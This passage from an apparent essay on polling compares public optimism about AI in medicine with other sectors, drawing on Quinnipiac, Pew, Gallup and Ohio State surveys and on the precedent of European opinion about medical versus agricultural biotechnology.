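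Kikuchi and colleagues found that people who are excited about AI are much more likely to use chatbots for health, but a correlation at one moment can't show that excitement leads to use. They could be excited because they have found chatbots useful. The link between use and optimism also varies with the question. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, 74% of people who used AI very often expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 20% of those who never used it. For medical advances, the figures were 70% and 50%.

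The 2026 Annenberg survey suggests the opposite, since heavy users and non-users differed more on medical research than on the arts. This may be because Annenberg let doubtful non-users answer that good and bad effects would be equal, while Quinnipiac made them choose between the two. Also, so few people in any group were optimistic about the arts that the gap there could only be small.

Asking the same people repeatedly would provide better evidence. If those who lost trust in AI companies one year turned against medical AI the next, and the reverse sequence was rare, distrust would likely have spread from the companies to medical AI. Pew's standing panel is suited to this. For a more direct test, researchers could show a random half of a sample a report of an AI company's misconduct in another field, then ask everyone about software that reads X-rays. The experiments by Manoli and colleagues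 came close but didn't ask about medicine.

### Biotechnology in Europe

Genetic engineering is the closest precedent for a technology that people like only for its medical uses. The European Commission began asking about biotechnology in its regular public opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, in 1991. The 1996 survey covered six uses, including genetic tests, medicines made with modified bacteria, and modified food. In *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), George Gaskell of the London School of Economics and his colleagues reported that Europeans supported the tests and medicines much more than the food.

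Gaskell and his colleagues also found that people would accept some risk if they thought a use was beneficial and morally acceptable, but rejected uses they had moral doubts about, whatever the benefits. A medical purpose was not enough to overcome those doubts. Transplanting organs from genetically modified animals into people was among the least popular of the six uses, although it would save lives.

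Support for modified food fell in most EU countries between 1996 and 1999. In 1996 the British government linked "mad cow disease" to a fatal illness in people, which damaged trust in food regulators. Shipments of American modified soya began to arrive in Europe the same year. In early 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

By 2010 opponents of genetically modified food outnumbered supporters by about three to one, according to *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, a later report by Gaskell and colleagues. In the same survey, 64% approved of gene therapy and 63% approved of embryonic stem cell research. These figures somewhat overstate the contrast, because people who wanted strict laws were counted as approving of the medical technologies, while the food question asked whether the technology should be encouraged. Still, the long and bitter dispute over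 food had not turned most Europeans against medical biotechnology.

Gaskell's colleague Martin Bauer offered a reason in *Distinguishing red and green biotechnology* (2005). He argued that serious newspapers had taught their readers to separate "red" biotechnology (medicine) from "green" biotechnology (farming and food). On this account, people made the distinction because of years of coverage, and different coverage could have blurred it.

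Nuclear technology followed a similar course in the United States. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies and X-rays as 22nd, although both expose people to radiation. Experts ranked X-rays as riskier than nuclear power.

The comparison between AI and biotechnology is strongest on benefits. Genetically modified crops lowered costs for farmers but gave shoppers no benefit they could see or taste, while diabetics could see why genetically engineered insulin was useful. Patients can likewise see how AI in medicine might help them, whereas people expect publishers to gain most from AI in news. Both cases also show that people can judge one use of a technology harshly for years without judging every other use the same way.

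The comparison with genetically modified food and modern medicines fits AI less well when we look at suppliers. Europeans got modified food and medicines from different companies and shops, under different regulators. But one AI firm may sell a chatbot that writes a pupil's essay, makes fake pictures of a politician and explains a blood test, so a scandal at that firm would affect all these uses at once.

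Medical AI also differs from medical biotechnology in its name. Few patients who inject insulin think of it as a genetically modified product, but hospitals and pollsters call medical software "AI", the same term people hear in stories about job losses. Bauer's distinction between red (medical) and green (agricultural) biotechnology has no equivalent in AI that the public would recognise. If such a distinction depends on newspapers drawing it, medical AI is less protected from distrust of other uses than medical biotechnology was. Young adults may already be the least inclined to separate medical AI from other AI, which would fit with their opinions of both having worsened together.

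### A falling level and a shrinking lead

Even a clear fall in hope for medical AI wouldn't show that the gap between medicine and other fields was narrowing. Ohio State's poll and Pew's outcomes question cover only medicine, so they measure how hopeful people are about medical AI but not whether they are more hopeful about it than about AI in other fields.

A shrinking lead would not prove spillover either. Suppose that a fifth of the people who were hopeful about AI in each sector changed their minds. With Pew's 2024 figures, medicine would fall from 44% to 35%, education from 24% to 19% and elections from 9% to 7%. Medicine's lead would shrink from 20 points to 16 over education and from 35 points to 28 over elections, because it started with more optimists, even though every sector lost the same proportion of them. Stronger evidence of spillover would be medicine losing a larger proportion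 of its optimists than the other sectors.

Quinnipiac's polls appear to show a decline in optimism about medicine. Medicine lost 27% of its supporters between 2025 and 2026, compared with 16% for education and 11% for daily life, and its lead over education shrank from 27 points to 16. But medicine was also the only one of the three whose wording changed, from "medical advances" to "health care". That change might have lowered support by about 11 points, so medicine's lead might have held if the wording had stayed the same.

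Only one repeated set of American survey questions here covers medicine, and it concerns AI's ability rather than its impact. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. In 2023, about two-thirds said it was worse at giving medical advice. By 2026 that share had fallen by five points. The equivalent share fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and hardly at all for hiring recommendations. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as people, not better.

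Opinion of AI's medical ability has therefore improved slightly, at about the same rate as opinion of its ability to drive or give financial advice. Over the same period, Ohio State found that people had become less willing to have AI used in their care. People can think AI is more capable and still want it less, particularly if they object because of concerns about their records or their doctor's attention.

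Quinnipiac's 2026 question could provide the missing measure of medicine's lead, since it covered AI in health care, education and daily life with the same answer options. When Quinnipiac repeated the daily-life item in September 2026, 53% expected more harm than good, about the same as in March, despite a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents. Repeating the health care and education items in the same words would show whether AI is losing support faster in medicine than in education.
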